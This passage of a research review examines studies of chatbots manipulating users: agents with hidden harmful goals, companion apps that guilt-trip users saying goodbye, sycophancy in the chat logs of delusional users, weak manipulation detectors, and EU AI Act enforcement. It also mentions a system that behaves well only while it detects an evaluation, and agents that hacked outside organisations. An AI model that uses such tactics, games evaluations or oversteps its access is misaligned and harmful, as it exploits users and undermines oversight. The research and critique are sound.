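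The results don't establish that fear and guilt put people off, because the researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the cues. The model decided when to use each cue and could see how the conversation was going, so it may have used guilt mainly when people resisted. Suppose a chatbot talks to 200 receptive users and 200 resistant ones, and uses guilt on 40 of the receptive users and 160 of the resistant ones. Resistant users would then make up 80% of those who got guilt but only 20% of those who didn't, so guilt would appear to put people off even if it had no effect.

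| Users | Persuaded without guilt | Persuaded with guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive | 96 of 160 (60%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Resistant | 4 of 40 (10%) | 24 of 160 (15%) |
| All | 100 of 200 (50%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

Guilt raises the success rate by 5 points in each group. But it appears to halve the rate overall, because the chatbot mostly used it on people who were hard to persuade.

Differences between topics could have a similar effect. Facial recognition gives a model more opportunity to frighten people than a tax on private schools does, and views on facial recognition may also be harder to shift. The analysis was also exploratory. Akbulut and colleagues tested many pairs of cues and outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so a few of the correlations may be due to chance.

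Fear and guilt may really have backfired, since people often resent pressure. To test this, researchers would have to randomise the cue itself, for example by adding a guilt appeal at the same point in half the conversations and leaving everything else unchanged.

When a language model played the participant in the same experiment, 64.5% of replies contained a cue under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, more than double the rates with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think the simulated participants behaved differently from real ones. They also note that they could prompt the model more aggressively when no real person would read the replies, so the two sets of conversations may not be strictly comparable. Either way, tests with simulated users may overstate how often a model manipulates the public.

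### What the flip cards leave out

The flip cards were as one-sided as the model. Someone whose cards favoured the risky fund read three arguments for it and three against the steady fund. The comparison therefore shows how much more a partisan chatbot moves people than partisan reading material does, but not how much it moves them compared with a balanced summary or no message. On policy, 31% of people whose cards argued against their beliefs switched sides, and it is unclear how many would have done so after reading both sides.

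The odds ratios also depend on how well the cards worked. The cards strengthened 58% of eligible beliefs in the health task but only 17% in the investment task. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards worked better because they looked like reviews from ordinary users, while the investment cards looked like analysts' opinions. Because the model is compared with the cards, this difference may partly explain why it seems weak on health and strong on investment.

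The bigger problem is that the outcomes don't separate manipulation from persuasion. A belief counts as flipped whether the model correctly explained that the steady fund spreads risk across 500 companies or frightened someone with an unfounded warning of a crash. More than 90% of policy replies under non-explicit steering contained none of the eight cues, and the model still did better than the cards, so much of its effect could have come from ordinary argument. Adding a group that talks to a model restricted to accurate, relevant reasons would help separate the two.

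Neither choice was clearly wrong, since a cautious person may reasonably prefer the steady fund and someone investing for the long term may prefer the risky one. A reversed belief in this experiment is evidence of influence, but it is little evidence of a harmful outcome.

### Choices with a right answer

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, measured harm more directly by giving 233 people decisions with one good option and three harmful ones. In a financial decision, such as buying a fitness tracker, the harmful options were a probable scam, an overpriced model and a cheap one with an expensive subscription. In an emotional decision, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend, they were avoiding the problem, venting and self-blame.

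Each participant made three decisions of one kind, with help from one of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o:

- a neutral agent that tried to benefit the user;
- a manipulative agent that earned 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one;
- a strategy-enhanced agent with the same hidden goal and a list of manipulative strategies from psychology.

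Participants rated all four options out of 10, talked to the agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The main outcome was a harmful shift, meaning a switch from the good option to a harmful one or from one harmful option to another.

| | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Strategy-enhanced agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: harmful shift | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: shift to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
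| Emotional: harmful shift | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: shift to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures for harmful shifts, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the manipulative one, but its effect sizes match the figures in the table. Those effect sizes use Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions on a stretched scale:

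*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂.

The manipulative agent's effect size for harmful shifts was 0.68 for both financial and emotional decisions, which is between the conventional values for a medium effect (0.5) and a large one (0.8). The corresponding odds ratios were about 4 for financial decisions and 5 for emotional ones.

These effects are large, and the harm is easier to see than in Google DeepMind's investment task. But the neutral agent was a helpful adviser, and nearly a third of people switched to the good option after talking to it. The gap between the agents combines the damage the manipulative agent did with the benefit its users missed by not getting good advice. A group that rated the options twice without talking to a chatbot would have shown how much of the gap came from each.

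The sample was also small, with about 39 people in each of the six groups, and each person made three decisions. The test that Sabour and colleagues used to compare the groups treats those decisions as independent, but a trusting person may have followed the agent's advice all three times. The reported significance levels therefore probably understate the uncertainty, though a difference of around 30 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

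Adding the list of strategies made almost no difference to harmful shifts. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to influence people, but the manipulative agent's prompt also included the participant's personality traits and told it to consider the associated vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. A capable model with those instructions may not need a list, and the experiment doesn't show what an objective would do without any personal information. The result resembles the policy findings at Google DeepMind, where extra encouragement to manipulate also did little once the model had a goal.

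The strategy-enhanced agent rarely used shame or guilt. Its most common strategy was giving people pleasant feelings, which accounted for 45.8% of its replies in emotional decisions and 29.8% in financial ones. Guilt trips accounted for 5.1% and 2.4%, respectively. A detector that flagged only threatening or shaming language would have missed most of what this agent did.

Most participants liked the agents that were manipulating them. In the financial decisions, 86.8% found the manipulative agent helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Participants weren't asked directly about ulterior motives, but in the financial decisions 13.2% of those who used the manipulative agent mentioned signs of one, as did 28.9% of those who used the strategy-enhanced agent. The list of strategies apparently made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective. In the emotional decisions,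 fewer than 10% of either group mentioned anything suspicious.

### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

People often ask chatbots for advice on open questions. *The Hidden Puppet Master* studied this kind of advice with 1,035 people in the United States and United Kingdom, and its dataset is called PUPPET. Participants picked a question they might plausibly ask, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. The investing statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Participants then exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again.

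The experiment had six conditions. In four of them, the model had a hidden incentive and a set of manipulative tactics. The incentive was either harmful, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot, or prosocial, such as promoting the user's wellbeing. In the other two, the model had no hidden incentive. Each of the three setups (harmful, prosocial and no incentive) was run once with the user's personal profile given to the model and once without it.

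Ratings moved by about 16 points on average, but this figure ignores direction, so a rise of 16 points and a fall of 16 points average to 16. It also includes the small differences in where people place a slider each time they use it. When the researchers took direction into account, the average shift was only 3.3 points, and the typical participant hardly moved. Both averages include people who talked to a model with no hidden incentive, so neither isolates the effect of manipulation.

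The comparison between conditions is more informative. People whose model had a harmful incentive were more likely to move towards the belief that served it, with an odds ratio of 2.01. The paper calls them "twice as likely", but an odds ratio of 2 means double the odds, not double the probability. If 40% of people would have moved that way otherwise, the share would rise to about 57%, or 1.4 times as many.

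The researchers then tested whether existing methods for judging a transcript could identify the conversations that changed people's beliefs most. A prompt based on MentalManip, the dataset of film dialogues, had a correlation of −0.02 with the size of the change in belief. Prompts for detecting courtroom manipulation and lying did no better, at 0.04 and 0.01. The only significant correlation, 0.14, came from a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was. These methods may still detect manipulative language well, but the amount of such language in a conversation was almost unrelated to how far the person's belief moved.

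Asking language models to predict the belief change directly worked better. Four models read each conversation and the person's first rating, then predicted the second. Their predicted shifts correlated with the actual shifts at 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, and its predictions accounted for about a fifth of the variation in actual shifts. Adding the person's age, income, personality and other details barely helped.

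The average shift was 3.3 points. GPT-4o underestimated it at 2.0, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B overestimated it at 5.5 and 6.1. DeepSeek V3.1's average prediction was close, at 3.2, but fell to 2.1 when the researchers gave it personal details.

Despite the correlation of 0.46, GPT-4o's predictions were only slightly more accurate than assuming that nobody would change. They were off by 14.3 points on average, while assuming no change would have been off by about 15.7 points, the average size of the shift. Part of the correlation may also come from where people started rather than from the conversation, since someone who starts at 95 has much more room to fall than to rise. The models tested are old, and newer ones may do better. For now, a predicted shift could help auditors choose which conversations to examine first, but it can't replace asking people what they believe.

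### How much facts do

Experiments on political persuasion give some idea of what makes a chatbot's arguments persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing the prompt made them up to 27% more so. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using a larger model had smaller effects. The successful methods worked mainly by getting the models to supply more information.

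In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. The conversations changed people's preferences more than video advertisements typically do. The models relied mostly on relevant facts and evidence and made little use of sophisticated psychological techniques.

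These findings help explain why tripling the rate of manipulative cues made so little difference to people's views on policy. If a model already has a long list of arguments, telling someone she should feel guilty may not make it much more persuasive.

An argument full of factual claims isn't necessarily rational persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Lin and colleagues also found inaccurate claims, and in all three countries they studied, models supporting right-wing candidates made more of them. Someone who changes her vote because of an invented statistic has been deceived, even if the conversation was calm and appealed only to her reason.

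Applying these results to personal decisions is also risky. Someone who disagrees with a chatbot about rail policy loses nothing by ignoring its disapproval, but a lonely person who talks to the same companion chatbot every night may care a great deal about what it appears to feel. Guilt could influence that person more, and facts less, than in a policy discussion.

### What researchers can't ethically test

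Ethics rules limit the harm that researchers may expose participants to, so the most worrying kinds of manipulation are the hardest to study. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental illnesses and used hypothetical decisions. *The Hidden Puppet Master* avoided self-harm, illegal activity and other high-stakes subjects. In Google DeepMind's research, participants could lose at most a small bonus.

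These precautions are sensible, but they make it difficult to say how large the effects would be elsewhere. The experiments may overstate the effects if people give in more easily when nothing important depends on the answer. They may also understate them, because they leave out many of the people whom a manipulative chatbot might affect most, such as depressed teenagers, and none of the three tested a relationship lasting months.

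Informed consent can also distort the results, because people warned that a chatbot will try to manipulate them will probably be on their guard. The experiment would then measure how well they resist manipulation they expect. Participants in all three studies therefore learned the full purpose only at the end. This explanation protects them, but it also prevents researchers from testing whether the manipulation alone would last a year, since a later follow-up would measure the effect of manipulation followed by an explanation.

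Researchers can get closer to real use without making anyone's situation worse. If a company's chatbot already shames people who try to cancel, the company could turn the shaming off for a random half of its users and compare what the two groups do. This would measure how the messages affect real customers, including vulnerable ones. But the other half would still be exposed to a practice the company had reason to think was harmful, so an ethics committee might reasonably ask why the company didn't turn it off for everyone. Outside researchers would also need the company's cooperation. Without it, they can show volunteers copies of messages that real products send, as some have done with companion apps, or study the products from the outside.

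## Finding manipulation in deployed chatbots

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, and most of them earn more when people talk for longer. A user's wishes and the company's interests therefore conflict most clearly when the user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how real apps respond to goodbyes, then tried the apps' messages on volunteers.

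The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In records from two chatbot services and an earlier experiment, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell such as "gtg" or "talk to you later". The share rose above half among some of the longest conversations.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

The researchers audited six apps, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing the user. GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then the researchers sent a goodbye from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, using a new account or a fresh chat each time so that nothing carried over. The paper's abstract mentions "1,200 real farewells", but the users were simulated and only the replies came from real products.

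Two of the researchers then read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics, with almost perfect agreement. The share of replies that were manipulative was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app from a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. The widely quoted figure of 37% (374 of 1,000 replies) excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the rate to 31%.

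Most conversations have no goodbye, so neither figure is the share of conversations that contain manipulation. If users of the five apps said goodbye about as often as people did in the earlier records, 37% of goodbyes would be roughly 4–9% of conversations. The average also counts every app equally, however many people use it.

The differences between apps show that a companion doesn't have to behave this way, but they don't explain why some do. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Some characters may be possessive because someone wrote them that way, and if so, the app's developer may not have planned the guilt trip. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from developers' prompts, from training or from something else.

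### How long people stayed, and why

Three experiments followed, with 3,458 US adults after exclusions (3,300 in the abstract). In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. The software then prompted them to send a goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. Those who stayed received a small bonus for the extra time, but didn't know about it until afterwards.

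In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines these results with the audit.

| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
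| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The audit percentages add up to more than 100 because some replies used several tactics.

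All five replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" reply. It is so large because people who got the neutral farewell hardly wrote anything. In absolute terms, the most effective reply added about three messages and 82 seconds.

To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked them how curious, angry, guilty or entertained they had felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed longer and sent more messages and words after the "one more thing" reply. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after all five replies, but not why they stayed longer, which is consistent with a short burst of complaint. Guilt and enjoyment did not measurably explain any of the effects. This evidence is weaker than the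 evidence that people stayed, because participants rated their feelings after the chat had ended, and the extra minutes may have affected their answers.

Users' replies broadly support these explanations. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had answered a manipulative message. About three-quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST" to a chatbot that had just described grabbing the user by the arm. Others wrote "weirdo..." or "Are you threatening me?", and these messages also counted as engagement.

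A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that "one more thing" worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. This suggests that appeals to curiosity work without much rapport, but a ten-minute difference can't show how appeals to guilt would affect someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

People who read the needy or restraining replies were more likely to say that they would quit the app, that they would criticise it to others, and that the company should be liable. "One more thing" had no significant effect on any of these, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. A company that chose its replies by tracking engagement and complaints could therefore easily settle on "One more thing", the tactic that held people longest. However, the experiment measured only people's stated reactions to an imaginary app.

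### Whether a longer goodbye fits the working definition

The working definition requires the person to do something. Sending three more messages counts, but it is a very small action, and many participants used those messages to say goodbye again.

The control group is an imperfect baseline because the neutral farewell ended the conversation, while "I want to say one more thing" invites a reply. Any open question might have kept people a little longer, including a useful one such as "Shall I save that recipe before you go?" A group that received such a question would show how much of the effect came from manipulation. The participants also said goodbye because the software told them to, not because they had decided to leave, and people who needed to go might have ignored Jessie.

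Exploitation is hardest to establish for the most effective reply. A friend who had something to say before you left would use the same words, and curiosity would be a fitting response. In the experiment, the line was scripted and Jessie had nothing in particular to add, so the curiosity was unwarranted, but a reader who saw only the reply couldn't know that. "Please don't leave, I need you!" is a much clearer case of exploitation, because logging off does a chatbot no harm. Yet it was among the least effective replies, and guilt didn't explain its effect.

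The experiment shows that the apps' tactics can change what people do, and the audit shows that several apps use them. Where the replies exploit people, this is evidence of process harm. There is much less evidence of outcome harm. Losing 82 seconds once hardly matters, and nobody has measured the effects on people who get such replies every night.

### Examining real conversation logs

Logs of real use contain neither simulated users nor scripted goodbyes, but they are private and far too long for people to read in full. Researchers therefore have an LLM judge label the logs, and they check a sample by hand. Two large analyses from 2026 used this method on very different groups of users.

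*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examines the chats of 19 people who had experienced psychological harm, many of them recruited through a support group. One had died by suicide. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. After reading samples, the researchers defined 28 codes for user and chatbot behavior. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score each message against these codes, with the three preceding messages as context.

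The chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of its messages and implied that it was sentient in 21.2%. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. More than 70% of the chatbot's messages contained some form of sycophancy, a category that ranges from dismissing contrary evidence to summarising what the user said.

The researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of 81 and 82 of 133 respectively. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. After violent thoughts, it encouraged the user in a third of cases and discouraged violence in 16.7%. (One sentence in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, apparently by confusing the two.)

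On a sample of 560 messages, Gemini agreed with the human majority (average kappa 0.57) about as well as the humans agreed with one another (0.61). Its agreement was poor for some codes, however. For the code that covers a chatbot misrepresenting its own abilities, it was only 0.08, so counts of that behaviour are very unreliable.

The larger problem is that everyone in the sample had been harmed. The researchers even excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. If GPT-4o flattered unharmed users just as often, the 70% would reflect how GPT-4o generally behaves and wouldn't help explain how delusions develop. It would help to compare these logs with those of unharmed people who used the same model in the same months for as many hours. Moore and colleagues accept that their codes describe these conversations but can't identify delusional ones. In an interview for *Huge Study of Chats Between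 Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Moore said only that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" the spirals.

Anthropic's researchers had the opposite kind of sample, with many ordinary users and little information about any of them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest for three kinds of "disempowerment potential": that the user would come to believe something false, hand over moral judgments to Claude, or let Claude make personal decisions for them. It rated each kind as none, mild, moderate or severe. Another step grouped and summarised similar cases so that the researchers could study patterns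 without reading anyone's chats.

Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe rating, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. In the typical case of distorted belief, the user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it emphatically, and the user built on the answer. Claude rarely made up facts.

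Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. They found signs involving users' beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and users' actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". The researchers think these rates are probably too low, since most people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't return to say so.

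The accuracy of the ratings is hard to judge. Opus came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a program that always answered "mild" would do that for everything except the severe cases. When a behaviour is as rare as 0.076%, a few false alarms per thousand conversations could also outnumber the real cases.

Neither team set out to measure manipulation itself. A user who asks Claude to write a break-up message has handed over a personal decision without being exploited, while a guilt trip at the end of a chat might not fit any of Anthropic's three categories. Both analyses also lack a comparison with what users would have believed or done without the chatbot, so they can show that a troubling exchange happened but not what difference it made.

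User ratings don't fill this gap. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share fell below average only where users appeared to have acted or judged against their own values, often with signs of regret. A company that looked for manipulation by reading complaints would miss most users who had come to believe something untrue.

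### When each message looks harmless

Suppose a companion chatbot comments on a user's friends 40 times over two months. If it gives her a reason to stay in 30 times and encourages her to see them only twice, it is probably isolating her, even though a careful reader might find nothing wrong with any single message. "They sound busy this week" is kind when her friends haven't called, and "You don't have to go if you're tired" is kind when she has had a long day.

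To detect this, someone has to count the discouraging comments across conversations and compare the result with what a good adviser would have said. The comparison matters because her friends may really be unkind, in which case 30 discouraging comments out of 40 could be fair.

Most current methods don't cover a user's whole history with a chatbot. Gemini had only three earlier messages as context when it labelled the delusional users' chats. Opus had whole conversations, which showed that potential for false beliefs usually grew as a conversation went on, while the other two kinds mostly stayed level. But it couldn't connect one conversation with the next. One of the 19 users in the Gemini analysis had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted that message into new chats and kept refining it. Anyone who examined those chats separately would see several odd openings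 but miss the relationship that connected them.

Linking a person's conversations would help detect slow manipulation, but it would also mean keeping a record of their private life over months, so a company would need to ask users first. Sharma and colleagues analyzed only single conversations for privacy reasons.

Outside researchers have even less data. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that wants to find the right moment to intervene in an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. Because they can't get large numbers of private chats, the researchers are reading court documents from cases of alleged harm and simulating long relationships between chatbots and artificial users. Court documents have the same weakness as the logs of delusional users, since people whose relationships with chatbots go well don't sue. Simulations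 can include harmless relationships, but the simulated users may not grow attached the way people do.

Another proposal lets users keep the record themselves. *EchoGuard* (Kandala, Manchanda and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for people who suspect that someone in their life is manipulating them. After a worrying exchange, users fill in a questionnaire about what the other person said, how they felt and whether they began to doubt themselves. The program stores the answers as a knowledge graph, a network of people, events, emotions and phrases, with links showing how they relate.

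The program then searches the network for six patterns, including gaslighting and emotional blackmail. One sign of gaslighting would be repeated links between events with the same person and feelings of self-doubt, together with phrases like "you're imagining things". EchoGuard then asks the user a question, such as what a phrase implied about the user's obligations, instead of giving a verdict. Its instructions forbid it to call anyone an abuser or tell the user to leave.

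Nobody has reported testing EchoGuard on users. Kandala and colleagues only propose a randomised trial, which would use invented conversations, including some in which a person is assertive but not manipulative. They designed EchoGuard for manipulation between people, where a user who logs only the bad interactions gives the program a one-sided history. Applying it to chatbots would remove this weakness because a chatbot's transcript is complete, but the comparison with a good adviser would still be missing.

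### Warning people during the conversation

DISARM, the interface by Smith and colleagues that highlights and explains manipulative wording, is more developed. After the third reply, a notice tells the user that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags under its replies name the kind of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social), and the user can click to see what hidden aim a tactic may serve. A summary in the style of a nutrition label counts the tactics used so far. The researchers removed a more detailed panel that stayed open beside the chat because people in 12 early interviews had largely ignored it.

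The test of DISARM's final version involved 488 US adults who wanted advice on everyday subjects such as managing money. Each person talked to an agent built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief without revealing its agenda. A random 238 saw DISARM's warnings, and the other 250 had an ordinary chat window. All participants rated the belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

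People who saw warnings moved an average of 3.3 points towards the agent's goal, 78% less than the 15.3 points for people who saw none. After allowing for differences between topics, the gap was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3), so the warnings changed more than awareness. They also reduced people's trust in the agent's intentions (3.5 out of 7, against 5.0 without warnings) and, to a lesser extent, their stated willingness to act on its advice. Whether the warnings changed decisions is unknown, because nobody in the experiment had to invest money or otherwise act on the advice.

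The timing of warnings may matter. At the end, the researchers told both groups what the agent had been trying to do. People who had seen no warnings then thought less of its advice, but still rated it higher than those warned during the conversation did.

Even with warnings on the screen, people offered no resistance in 40.5% of their messages. They challenged the agent's motives about one-sixth as often as they disputed what it said. Those who went along more often also tended to move further towards the agent's goal, although they may already have been easier to persuade.

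Part of the 78% may reflect general suspicion. Someone who reads that a chatbot could be manipulative may discount everything it says, or may report a smaller change of mind because that seems the sensible answer. The experiment had no group that saw a single plain warning without the tags and explanations, and none that saw DISARM used with an honest adviser.

DISARM also relied on the agent's plans, which no deployed product would provide. Before each reply, the agent had to write a plan that included any tactic and hidden aim, and the interface displayed it. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text of 100 replies alone, two of them agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.35 to 0.49), and a language model hardly agreed with either of them (0.01 to 0.11). With labels that unreliable, DISARM would often warn people about good advice and fail to flag bad advice.

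People may be able to spot some manipulation without labels. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a later summary of the farewell research, reports that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. A short general lesson about "one more thing" messages might therefore protect companion-app users without a classifier, and it would be much cheaper to test.

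## What laws and developers' rules require to be shown

The European Union's AI Act bans manipulation using wording close to the working definition. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this leads someone to a decision they "would not have otherwise taken" and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, under the same harm condition.

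Both bans took effect in February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from the same month, explain how the Commission interprets each condition. The guidelines are not binding, and the announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. In July 2026 the European Union left the bans on manipulation unchanged but added two others to Article 5, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and on those that make child sexual abuse material.

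### Proving each condition

A regulator has to establish every condition, along with a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm.

Under Article 5(1)(a), the regulator first looks at the technique. Flashed images and inaudible sounds count as subliminal, but they have little relevance to written chat. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. "Purposefully manipulative" techniques aim to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting biases or psychological vulnerabilities. Despite the word "purposefully", the manipulation doesn't have to be intended by anyone. The guidelines cover a chatbot that learns manipulative techniques from its training text or user feedback, and cite Carroll, Chan and colleagues on this point. A company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and it took suitable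 precautions. The technique doesn't have to be hidden, because the ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist.

Transcripts are the obvious evidence of which techniques a system used. The system prompt, the training reward and the company's records of which replies it tried would also help. Passing a safety test proves less, because a system may behave well only during the test, as in the guidelines' example of one that detects an evaluation and behaves well until it ends.

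Under Article 5(1)(b), the regulator instead has to show that the system exploited a vulnerability. Protected groups include children under 18, older people with reduced cognitive capacities, people with disabilities and people in extreme poverty. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt may also count. Loneliness doesn't, because anyone can experience it, so Article 5(1)(b) gives lonely adults who use companion apps no extra protection. Exploiting their loneliness may still break Article 5(1)(a). Good evidence would be pairs of conversations that differ only in the user's circumstances, like those in which Jiang and colleagues found chatbots exploiting customers' money worries. A customer deep in debt might qualify for protection, but one who is short of cash before payday probably wouldn't.

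The next condition is that the system has either the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. A prompt containing the words "make them feel guilty" would be strong evidence of the objective. For the effect, the Commission requires only that the technique is likely to change behaviour or capable of changing it, not proof that it has already done so. This is judged partly by existing scientific knowledge, so a regulator could cite published experiments on similar messages before collecting any data from the app.

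Under Article 5(1)(a), the distortion must also "appreciably" impair people's ability to make an informed decision, which under the guidelines means a substantial reduction. An informed decision requires knowing the options and their risks and benefits. Researchers could test this by asking users, after they read a reply, what they are paying and whether they can rejoin later. The large experiments on Gemini and GPT-4o measured changes in beliefs and choices, so they offer only indirect evidence about understanding. Article 5(1)(b) does not require this impairment, on the reasoning that the people it protects are already less able to defend themselves.

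The next element to show is a decision the person would not otherwise have taken. The Act names no baseline for this, and the guidelines use at least three. Different passages compare the person's decision with what she would have done without the manipulative technique, without the interaction with the AI system, or if she had been "fully aware of the influences at play". The choice of baseline could decide a case, as it did in the earlier table. A randomised comparison with a neutral reply fits the first of these best. Because likelihood is enough, a regulator could rely on the average effect without identifying which users stayed because of the message.

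The usual benchmark is the average member of the group that the chatbot targets. If the chatbot tailors its messages closely to each user, the regulator may instead look at what it did to particular people, which would make their full conversation histories important evidence.

Finally, the harm must be significant. It can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, its significance depends on its severity, duration, reversibility, cumulative effects and scale, and on how vulnerable the affected people are. Medical records, bank statements and testimony could be relevant evidence. The regulator also considers whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. A company's internal tests for manipulation can therefore count for or against it, depending on whether it acted on the results.

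The guidelines apply the ban to some companion apps. They cite an app that makes users emotionally dependent and contributes to suicidal behaviour as an example of significant psychological harm. An app that uses a humanlike personality to increase engagement is outside the ban if it does not use manipulation likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

### The cancellation example under the AI Act

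Suppose the subscription app costs €10 a month and its chatbot sends Reply B to everyone who asks to cancel. The technique is probably manipulative, because the reply exploits shame and the company has no evidence about how former users feel. If 55% of users stay after Reply B and 40% stay after a neutral reply, the company's own figures would be good evidence that Reply B changes decisions.

Impairment is harder to show because the user can still read the price, and one unpleasant sentence may count as a minor influence. A regulator could argue that shame stopped her from thinking about the price at all, but would need evidence.

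The first condition that clearly fails is significant harm. A user who stays an extra month loses €10 and perhaps feels bad for an evening. If 100,000 people receive Reply B each month, about 15,000 more stay than after the neutral reply, and the company collects an extra €150,000. The guidelines treat scale as relevant, but they also require the effect on individuals to be significant in each case, so the company's total gain can't make up for small individual losses.

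Article 5(1)(b) would produce the same result for most users. The case is stronger if the app pursues people in serious debt, or the shaming continues for months and contributes to depression. The regulator would then have to separate the app's contribution from everything else in the person's life, and the guidelines exclude harm from outside causes that the company could not reasonably foresee.

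The penalties help explain the high threshold for harm. A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission says the bans should be read narrowly for this reason.

National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. However, according to *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, the law firm Cooley's summary of the July amendment, the EU's AI Office has sole responsibility in most sectors for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office would normally handle a complaint about ChatGPT, and a national authority would handle one about the subscription app if its developer used another company's model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports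 that the Act's first enforcement test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked outside organisations, so it will probably do little to clarify the law on manipulation.

### Consumer law

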